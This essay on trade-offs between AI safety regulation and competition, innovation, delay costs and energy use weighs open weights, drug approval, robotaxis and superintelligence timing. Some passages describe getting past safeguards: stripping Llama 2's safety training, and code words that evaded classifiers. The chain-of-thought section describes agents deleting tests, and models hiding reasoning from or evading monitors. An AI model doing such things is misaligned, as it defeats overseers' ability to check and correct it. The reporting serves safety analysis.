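*Weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published weights, which lets a start-up build on a strong model without paying its maker for every use. Publishing weights is probably the most effective check on the market power of companies that keep their models closed.

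Publishing a model's weights defeats most oversight requirements, because the publisher can't see what users do, block a criminal or recall a bad model. Users can also remove the model's safety training. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed it from Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics chip and less than $200.

A size threshold can't settle this conflict, because the most capable open models do the most for competition and would also do the most damage if misused. A rule that every developer must monitor its users would seem neutral but in effect ban open weights. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. In July 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, advised against restricting open weights for the time being and asked the government to watch for evidence of danger. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for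 open weights and address their particular risks, but he has not said where he would draw the line.

Developers could also remove dangerous knowledge before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. Filtering did not reduce the model's performance on unrelated subjects, and the model resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the missing material. This comes close to a risk-superior move, though the model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The experiment also used a model far smaller than the leading ones.

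### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

Size thresholds are one way to decide who carries the burden. Legislators also have to choose between the developer of a general model and the companies that adapt it, for example for hospitals. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model in which a poor choice reduces safety. It has four steps:

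1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist who adapts the model, or both.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer chooses a level of safety for the general model. Its cost is the square of that level.
4. The specialist raises safety further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase, and sells the product. If either company drops out, neither earns anything.

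In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, because customers pay for safety alone. If the two companies share revenue equally and there is no rule, each raises safety by 0.25, because going further would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. Safety reaches 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can then choose to contribute nothing to safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The developer saves 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

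| Rule, with revenue shared equally | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss can be larger. With equal revenue shares, a minimum of 0.38 lowers safety to 0.38. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by maintaining its own contribution, so the rule changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this simple kind has some weak rule on the specialist alone that backfires, as long as both companies get some of the revenue. When the companies can renegotiate their shares after the rule appears, a minimum of 0.49 still lowers safety to 0.49, and the developer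 takes 88 percent of the revenue.

Rules on both companies make both better off, which a promise alone could not do. If the developer raised safety to 0.5 on trust, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. The law makes the promise credible, which may be one honest reason some companies ask for regulation.

The model assumes that customers pay for all the safety they get, but the victims of a cyberattack are often not the AI company's customers. It also uses a single number for every kind of safety. Still, the basic mechanism is plausible, because a developer that can rely on its customers' legal duties has less reason to do the safety work itself. SB 53 regulates developers, and the AI Act will regulate both developers and specialists once its high-risk duties apply, so neither law matches the case in which regulation backfires.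 In the model, a strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety but shifts all of the specialist's profit to the developer, which is a concern for small companies that build on a large developer's AI model.

### Can an expensive rule kill people?

Graham and Wiener left out the ill health that may follow when a costly rule makes people poorer, but others have tried to estimate it. They start from the fact that richer people live longer on average, partly because they can afford better food, better medical care and safer cars.

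The argument reached American regulators through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 1991 a federal appeals court reviewed OSHA's rule that employers must lock machines off during repairs. Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote the fuel economy opinion a year later, suggested in a separate opinion that an expensive safety rule might cause more deaths than it prevented. In March 1992 the White House budget office used this idea to hold up an OSHA proposal on hazardous chemicals, which would have cost $163 million a year and prevented 8 to 13 deaths. The office assumed one extra death for every $7.5 million of cost, so it estimated that the proposal would cause about 22. After protests in Congress, it let the proposal go ahead.

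Whether a rule causes more deaths than it prevents depends on the assumed cost per death. Early estimates compared the death rates of rich and poor people, but illness also makes people poor, so these comparisons exaggerate how many deaths lost income causes. In 2021 the economists James Broughel and Kip Viscusi put the cost per death at about $109 million. The reasoning behind such estimates is roughly that people spend about a tenth of any extra income on health and safety, and pay about $11 million for each expected death they avoid. Losing $109 million therefore cuts their spending on health and safety by about $11 million, which leads to about one more death. At that rate, and after adjustment for inflation, the 1992 proposal would have caused about three deaths a year, fewer than it would have prevented.

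Broughel applied the argument to AI in *Important question*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the free-market group that sued over fuel economy standards. He assumed that every $75 million in costs causes one death. In his example, a rule costs $1 billion now and saves 50 lives in five years. The cost would cause about 13 deaths, so the rule would save a net 37 lives.

He then assumes that $750 million of the cost would otherwise have gone into investments growing at 7 percent a year, while the cost per death rises by 2 percent a year. He writes that after about ten years, the lost wealth would cause enough deaths to cancel the 50 lives saved. But by his own figures, the lost wealth corresponds to about 19 deaths after ten years, and reaching 50 takes about 33 years.

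Broughel adds that many AI rules save no lives because they have other purposes, yet still cause deaths through their cost. By this reasoning, the $448 million cost of California's rules on automated decisions would cause about six deaths in ten years, but so would spending $448 million on films or holidays. People spend money on many things besides a longer life, and fair treatment by a lender can be one of them. A rule that prevents fraud leaves people richer, so the same method should also count it as saving lives.

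The effect of compliance costs on mortality also depends on who pays them. A tax on poor families would probably shorten some lives, but taking $50 million from a frontier developer's shareholders would hardly change what they eat or drive. Broughel's single figure per death does not reflect that difference. The effect is more likely to matter for rules on high-risk systems, if hospitals and employers pass their costs on to patients and workers.

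Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is much stricter than Broughel's test. NHTSA values a prevented death at $14.1 million, so a rule that costs $50 million for each life saved would fail a cost-benefit test but pass Broughel's. His test therefore matters mainly where a law forbids the regulator from considering cost, and the Supreme Court has already rejected the argument behind it in the case of air quality limits.

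## What is lost when a useful AI system is held back?

Compliance budgets leave out what people lose when a useful AI system is delayed by the approval process or never released. Drug regulators have argued about this kind of loss for more than fifty years, and researchers have studied it more closely in drug regulation than in any other field.

### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by delaying one whose benefits outweigh its harms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built its reputation on avoiding the first error. In 1960 and 1961 its reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better safety data, while in other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective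 as well as safe.

The harm from holding back a useful system is usually harder to see than the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, a new drug would save 1,000 of them, and the regulator approves it a year late. The delay kills 1,000 people, but nobody can tell them apart from the other 9,000 who died. An FDA commissioner complained in 1974 that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

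Harm from a released product can be hard to trace, and people harmed by a delay sometimes know it. The painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that no doctor could say which patients the drug had harmed. Researchers led by an FDA scientist later estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. AIDS patients knew they were waiting for drugs, and in 1988 they protested at the FDA's headquarters.

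In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans, a gap he called the *drug lag*. He estimated that one British heart drug, practolol, could save 10,000 Americans a year. But Britain restricted practolol in 1975 because it damaged some patients' eyes. Similar drugs later proved to prevent deaths after heart attacks without that side effect, so the lag did lead to deaths, though practolol itself would also have harmed some patients.

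The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs a year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law. Critics replied that the fall had begun before the law and that other countries had seen one too. In 1985 Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delays led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency's strictness saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. The first range is so wide because it depends heavily on guesses about which foreign drugs worked.

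The evidence on faster drug approval is better because Congress changed the rules in 1992, letting the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards, though the FDA disputed some of their data. Hiring more reviewers seems to have been close to a risk-superior move, unlike hurrying them with deadlines.

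The FDA also began to approve some drugs on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, if the maker promised to run a full trial later. This brought HIV drugs to patients sooner, but it has worked less well for cancer. A 2024 study in *JAMA* found that of 46 such cancer approvals between 2013 and 2017, only 43 percent had been shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives after more than five years. Makena, a drug against premature birth, won approval in 2011, failed its later trial in 2019 and stayed on sale until 2023. Releasing a product first and checking it later only works if somebody does the checking and can then withdraw the product, and nobody can withdraw an AI model after its weights are published.

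### Self-driving cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared releasing self-driving cars for public use when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives over several decades in every scenario they tried, and in some it saved more than half a million.

Self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers would save relatively few lives through that advantage alone. If 40,000 people a year die on the roads and these cars take over a tenth of the driving, 400 fewer people die each year. The much larger estimates of lives lost by waiting depend on the assumption that the cars improve faster once they are driving among the public. If developers could learn as much from simulation and supervised tests, waiting would cause far fewer deaths than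 estimated.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since far exceeded the 10 percent mark. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same places. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

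IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent below the human rate. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data.

Studies using other methods have found similar results. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo staff, covers 56.7 million miles and reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. It found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse. An insurance study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found 92 percent fewer injury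 claims for Waymo than for drivers in general. It also found 90 percent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, which is a fairer comparison because Waymo's cars are new too.

Deaths are harder to compare. Roughly one and a quarter people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so 50 million miles would normally bring less than one death, and the absence of any in the IIHS data is weak evidence about the risk of death. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury. These results do not apply to Waymo's competitors, most of which do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators, but this method does not give a crash rate.

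Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that human drivers are a poor standard. Driverless taxis have blocked emergency vehicles, passed school buses and hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and they spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the Governors Highway Safety Association makes the opposite complaint, that the public expects these cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. The extra driving does not cancel the safety gain, since a taxi that drove 15 percent more miles for the same trips would still have about 63 percent fewer crashes per trip. Buses and trains are safer still, as Streetsblog says, but a city can have them alongside driverless taxis.

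### A person in the driver's seat

Some legislators want a human on board anyway. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy self-driving lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Boston city councillors proposed a similar rule for all self-driving vehicles in 2025. New York City required a trained specialist behind the wheel when it first allowed Waymo to test there that year.

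Requiring a human supervisor in the car is sensible for an untested system, but for Waymo the cost looks high relative to the benefit. Waymo estimated in September 2026 that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes in 270 million miles, or about three per million. If its injury crash rate is still 82 percent below the human rate, as it reported in June, its cars were in about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles. A supervisor paid $25 an hour in a car that averages 15 miles an hour would cost about $1.7 million per million miles. Even if supervisors prevented every remaining injury crash, preventing each one would cost about $2.4 million, roughly seven times NHTSA's figure for an average nonfatal injury. Some crashes injure several people and a few kill, so preventing them is worth more than that figure, but a supervisor couldn't prevent most crashes because another vehicle usually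 hits the driverless one.

Supervisors also stop paying attention. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was looking at her phone. If paying supervisors made the service unprofitable and it closed, the city would also lose the benefit of three fewer crashes per million miles. The rule would protect drivers' jobs, which is a legitimate aim and the main reason the Teamsters union supports it, but that benefit should be counted separately from safety.

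### Two radiologists or one

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and Germany's programme requires it. A Swedish trial tested an alternative in which AI software scored each image, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw counts.

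| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (diagnosed later, within about two years) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The main question was whether interval cancers, the ones screening misses, would rise. They fell by 12 percent, but there were so few cases that the true effect could be anywhere from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The trial shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't yet show that it was better.

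Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer turned up before the next screening. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, that drop should have been much larger. Many would presumably have surfaced at the next screening or later, and early treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused trouble, so the women were treated unnecessarily. Both kinds raise the share of cancers found at screening, because harmless cancers count as successes too. The improvement was in invasive cancers, which is reassuring, but only the next screening rounds can settle how many of the women benefited.

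A rule requiring two human readers would mostly give up savings in labour. In a programme of a million women, a 44 percent cut in readings would save about 880,000 of them, which is the work of about ten full-time radiologists at 50 readings an hour. This saving is small next to the cost of the programme, but it matters where posts stay vacant and women wait for results.

Requiring two radiologists need not mean missing the extra cancers found with AI, since the software can help two radiologists as well as one. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The study was not randomised, so part of the difference may come from which radiologists chose to use the software. The software can also serve as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third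 reader in breast cancer screening* cites a Swedish study in which two radiologists plus AI did better than two alone. A regulator who distrusts the software could start with two radiologists plus AI and drop the second radiologist once the longer follow-up results are in.

### When to build superintelligence

There are no trials of the most capable future models, so we have only arguments about what is lost by holding them back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case that waiting is dangerous in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them.

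He first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everybody, so *x* has to be below about 97 percent.

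The figure is startling mainly because 1,400 years is so long. If the gain were only 20 years, the same formula would allow a risk of 33 percent. Life expectancy is also an average, so at a risk of 97 percent it rises from 40 to 42 years even though everybody dies in 97 cases out of 100.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting has a price, because on his assumptions 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch. The best delay is

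*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
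|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The percentages in the left column are relative, so a 10 percent cut lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting doesn't help, and if it goes very fast, a short delay is enough.

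In Bostrom's analysis, the best launch date depends on people's preferences and circumstances. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, as should those who value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should prefer an earlier date. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. He adds that his results do not by themselves support any policy, since a badly run pause could backfire.

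The largest assumption in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive today count. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future generations count too. On the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it in favour of speed anyway. The reply was that the calculation covers one component of a fuller moral view. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not defend people who cite the 97 percent as a risk worth taking.

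In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a society choosing how far to go with AI that speeds up economic growth but might end humanity. In an example from the 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1 percent chance of losing the year of life then cancels out a 10 percent gain in consumption. In the United States a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, and the ratio rises as people get richer.

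In Jones's model, whether society should run a risky AI depends on how quickly well-being rises with income. Suppose the AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds less than the one before, which many economists find more realistic, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has taken a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it should not start at all. Jones acknowledges that the 1 and 2 percent figures are made up.

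In Jones's model, longer lives justify more extinction risk than greater wealth does. In a second version, with a one-time risk, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is about 5 percent when AI only makes people richer, but 29 percent when it also halves the death rate. Infinite wealth without longer lives raises the limit only to 7 percent. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and many would disagree. He also leaves out safety work that lowers the risk during a delay. Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in his code in 2025, found cases in which a pause was the best choice.

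The conclusions of both models therefore depend on medicine. The case for hurrying is strong if a superintelligence would soon stop people dying, but fairly weak if it would mainly make them richer. Even very good medical ideas have to be tested in trials, manufactured and adopted by hospitals. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety already limits how fast people adopt AI in high-stakes work, citing the two decades that self-driving cars took. If they are right, delaying a frontier model by a few months would harm patients less than one would estimate from Bostrom's daily death toll, because hospitals would not have used the model in those months.

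### Would a rival country take the lead?

Another argument for speed is that if regulation slows American companies but not Chinese ones, China may reach the most powerful systems first, leaving the world with the same dangers and less careful people in charge. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong.

How much a safety rule erodes a company's lead depends on the size of the lead and the type of rule. A 30-day test before each release sets a company back by 30 days, but it can train the next model in the meantime, so its lead shrinks by a month only once. A rule that made research 10 percent slower would set the company back 2.4 months after two years, and the delay would keep growing. Bostrom estimates that the leading developers are a small number of months apart. A lead of that size would probably survive the first rule, but the second might use it up. The same distinction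 between a one-time delay and a growing one applies to the companies' own proposals for a slower pace.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper from July 2026, Brian Jackson questions whether the first country to build advanced AI will come out ahead. He describes a sprint to build it, followed by a marathon in which countries use it, gaining benefits but also bearing the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. In his illustration, a runner-up whose costs are just 5 percent lower eventually overtakes the winner of the sprint.

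That result depends a lot on how much damage the accidents do. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the winner starts three years early but its accidents do 90 in damage a year. It nets 10 a year, while the more careful runner-up nets 14.5 and catches up in about seven years. If the winner's accidents do only 20 in damage, the two net 80 and 81, and catching up takes 240 years. Careful management therefore decides Jackson's race when AI does nearly as much damage as good, and is otherwise a useful but minor advantage. A military lead might also end the contest before the runner-up had time to catch up.

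The experience of self-driving car companies gives Jackson some support. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's fatal crash in 2018 and a 2023 accident in which a car from General Motors' Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian were enough to shut down both programmes. Waymo, meanwhile, kept expanding. But the measures Jackson has in mind are mostly about how people deploy AI and recover from failures. They strengthen the case for managing accidents well, but have little bearing on whether to delay a model's release.

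### Lost or postponed

When a developer releases a useful AI system a month late, users lose a month of its benefits, not the lifetime total that opponents of delay often cite. If a new model is worth $1 billion a month more to its users than the old one, a 30-day test costs them $1 billion, however many years they go on using the model. If the developer releases four such models a year and each waits 30 days, the loss to weigh against the accidents that testing prevents is $4 billion a year.

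For some people, a month's delay means losing the whole benefit. A drug approved after a patient dies does nothing for that patient, and robotaxis come too late for someone killed by a drunk driver while the city was still considering them. Some products never arrive because the wait or the expense makes a company give up, and then the loss is the product's full lifetime value. Peltzman's missing drugs, if the law caused their absence, were losses of this kind. Rules can also delay the learning that would have made later versions better, as in Kalra and Groves's model, so a short wait can have longer-lasting effects.

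A regulator can reduce the permanent losses from delay without dropping the safety test. The FDA lets some seriously ill patients take a drug before approval if they have no good alternative. Before the public release of a model that finds security flaws, officials could likewise let hospitals and software makers use it. Someone would have to choose who gets access, and each added user would make theft or misuse a little more likely.

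## Does AI oversight conflict with saving energy?

Oversight uses electricity because the software that tests, filters and monitors AI models runs on the same kind of chips as the models. Some ways of saving energy also weaken oversight because they leave monitors with less to read. The two conflicts need separate estimates, since solving one does little to solve the other.

### The cost of checking every request

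The best measurements come from Anthropic, which protects its models with *safety classifiers*, separate models that read conversations and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version raised the computing needed to answer requests by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations.

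That version checked users' requests and the model's answers separately, and attackers learned to get past it with code words that made each side look harmless. A single classifier that read both sides together more than halved the rate of successful attacks, but it needed about 50 percent more computing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic then reduced the computing needed. A small model read everything and passed the most suspicious tenth to a larger one. Later, the first check was done by a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes, which needs almost no extra computing.

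| Design | Computing added to each request |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (2025) | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | About 36% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | About 7% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | About 1% |

The two middle figures are approximate because they come from applying the published compute ratios to the first figure. The same method gives 0.9 percent for the last design, close to the 1 percent reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The last design also refused only 0.05 percent of harmless requests, and testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Few changes fit the definition of a risk-superior move so well. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look for this one, since the first version made its models more expensive to run.

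The 1 percent figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a small one. The classifier covers only weapons, and each additional danger might need its own. An outside monitor cannot use a probe without access to the model's internal numbers.

Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, need more checking than chatbots. Developers typically have one frontier agent review the actions and reasoning of another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. If the reviewer used as much computing as the agent, it would double the computing used. The increase should normally be much smaller, because reading text takes less computing than writing it.

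Tests before release use very little computing by comparison. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes about 10²⁷ calculations and answering an average request takes about 8 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts to get past Anthropic's classifiers took less than a millionth of the computing needed for training. Ten million tests of agents, each using a thousand times as much computing as an average request, would still take less than 1 percent.

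### From percentages to terawatt-hours

If energy use rises in line with computing, the electricity that oversight adds each year is:

Added energy = overhead × share of AI energy spent answering requests × total AI energy

The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. These totals cover everything data centres do, including email and video as well as AI.

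The agency's growth rates imply an upper limit on how much electricity AI-focused data centres used in 2025. All data centres together used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of about 70 TWh. AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more, so their increase equalled a third of their 2025 consumption. Unless other data centres used less than before, that increase was at most about 70 TWh, and AI-focused data centres used at most about 210 TWh in 2025.

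The table assumes that these sites use 150 TWh in 2025 and, because the IEA expects their consumption to triple, 450 TWh in 2030. It also assumes that half of this energy goes into answering requests. This assumption has rough support from Bornstein and Bedi, who estimate that training a leading model and answering a year's requests take similar amounts of computing.

| Oversight of every request | Overhead | Added in 2025 | Added in 2030 | Share of all data-centre use in 2030 |
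|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with probes | 1% | 0.75 TWh | 2.25 TWh | 0.2% |
| The 2025 classifiers | 23.7% | 18 TWh | 53 TWh | 5.6% |
| A monitor as costly as the model | 100% | 75 TWh | 225 TWh | 24% |

If answering requests took 80 percent of AI's energy, every figure for added energy in the table would be 60 percent higher. The range is wide, but it depends mostly on how developers design the oversight. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), so even the largest figure in the table is about a quarter of one percent of that.

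The overhead also looks small next to other changes in AI. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, about five weeks of efficiency gains would offset an overhead of 23.7 percent. Total consumption still rises because more people use AI and use it for more demanding tasks. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The electricity for one task at the top of that range could run the 2025 classifiers on more than 4,000 simple questions.

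Oversight could also delay AI that saves energy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules by 2035. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what it expects data centres to use in 2030. The AI Act will delay some of these uses because it classifies AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. But energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills, so lighter safety rules would probably lead to only a small part of the savings.

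### Reasoning that monitors cannot read

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, helps monitors a great deal. For example, if a company tells an agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent writes that it will delete the tests instead, a monitor can stop it first.

A model repeats its whole calculation for every word or part of a word it writes, so writing out long reasoning uses a lot of energy. If a model writes 10,000 words of reasoning and a 500-word answer, cutting the reasoning to 2,000 words saves about three-quarters of the energy spent on writing. It also leaves the monitor a fifth as much reasoning to read.

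Researchers from several organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model's visible reasoning was a fragile source of evidence. Training could make it harder to read, or less faithful to how the model reached its decision. In September 2026, safety researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to reason less in visible text. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report such changes.

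AISI's tests point the same way. Without written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The tests do not show how often models do this without being told. Monitoring only a model's actions is not a full substitute for reading its reasoning, since recent models evaded such a monitor more often in a weakly protected test environment. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, conclude that some of the properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than they had expected.

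### Is efficiency to blame?

Present evidence suggests that AI oversight mostly does not conflict with saving energy. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied what makes models harder to monitor. They found that models that predicted text better after their initial training could also solve more problems without written reasoning. Later reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

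*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, presents further evidence that improving a model's text prediction makes its chain of thought harder to monitor. Developers would want better prediction even if electricity were free, because it makes models more capable.

Training a model to shorten its reasoning can make it harder to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used this as one of three ways to impair monitoring in test models. They then added a training stage that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's final output, and monitoring improved in all three cases. The result comes from models that the researchers had deliberately impaired, so it remains to be seen whether the method works on frontier models without making their reasoning long again. If it does, developers could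 keep much of the energy saving and recover some of the safety.

The design of the model also matters, but here lower energy use and weaker monitoring need not go together. A *looped* model passes its calculation through the same layers several times before it writes each word, and Astra reportedly works this way. Four passes take roughly four times as much computing as one, so a four-pass model saves energy only if it writes less than a quarter as many words. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two small models at different numbers of passes. For most tasks, the length of the written reasoning barely changed, so more passes would use more energy per answer. Length also did not explain the changes in how well monitors could follow the models.

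### Models that run on personal devices

Phones and laptops can now run small AI models without contacting a data centre. A phone that draws 5 watts for 10 seconds uses about 0.014 watt-hours. Bornstein and Bedi collect published estimates of 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours for a request to a large chatbot, around twenty times as much. The large model usually gives a better answer, so the comparison is fair only for tasks that both can do.

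Moving simple AI requests from data centres to phones would save a modest amount of energy, because these requests account for little of AI's consumption. The IEA calculates that if simple AI answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Handling all of them on phones would save less than that, which is under 1 percent of what data centres use today. Phones are worst at handling the heavy uses, such as agents and video.

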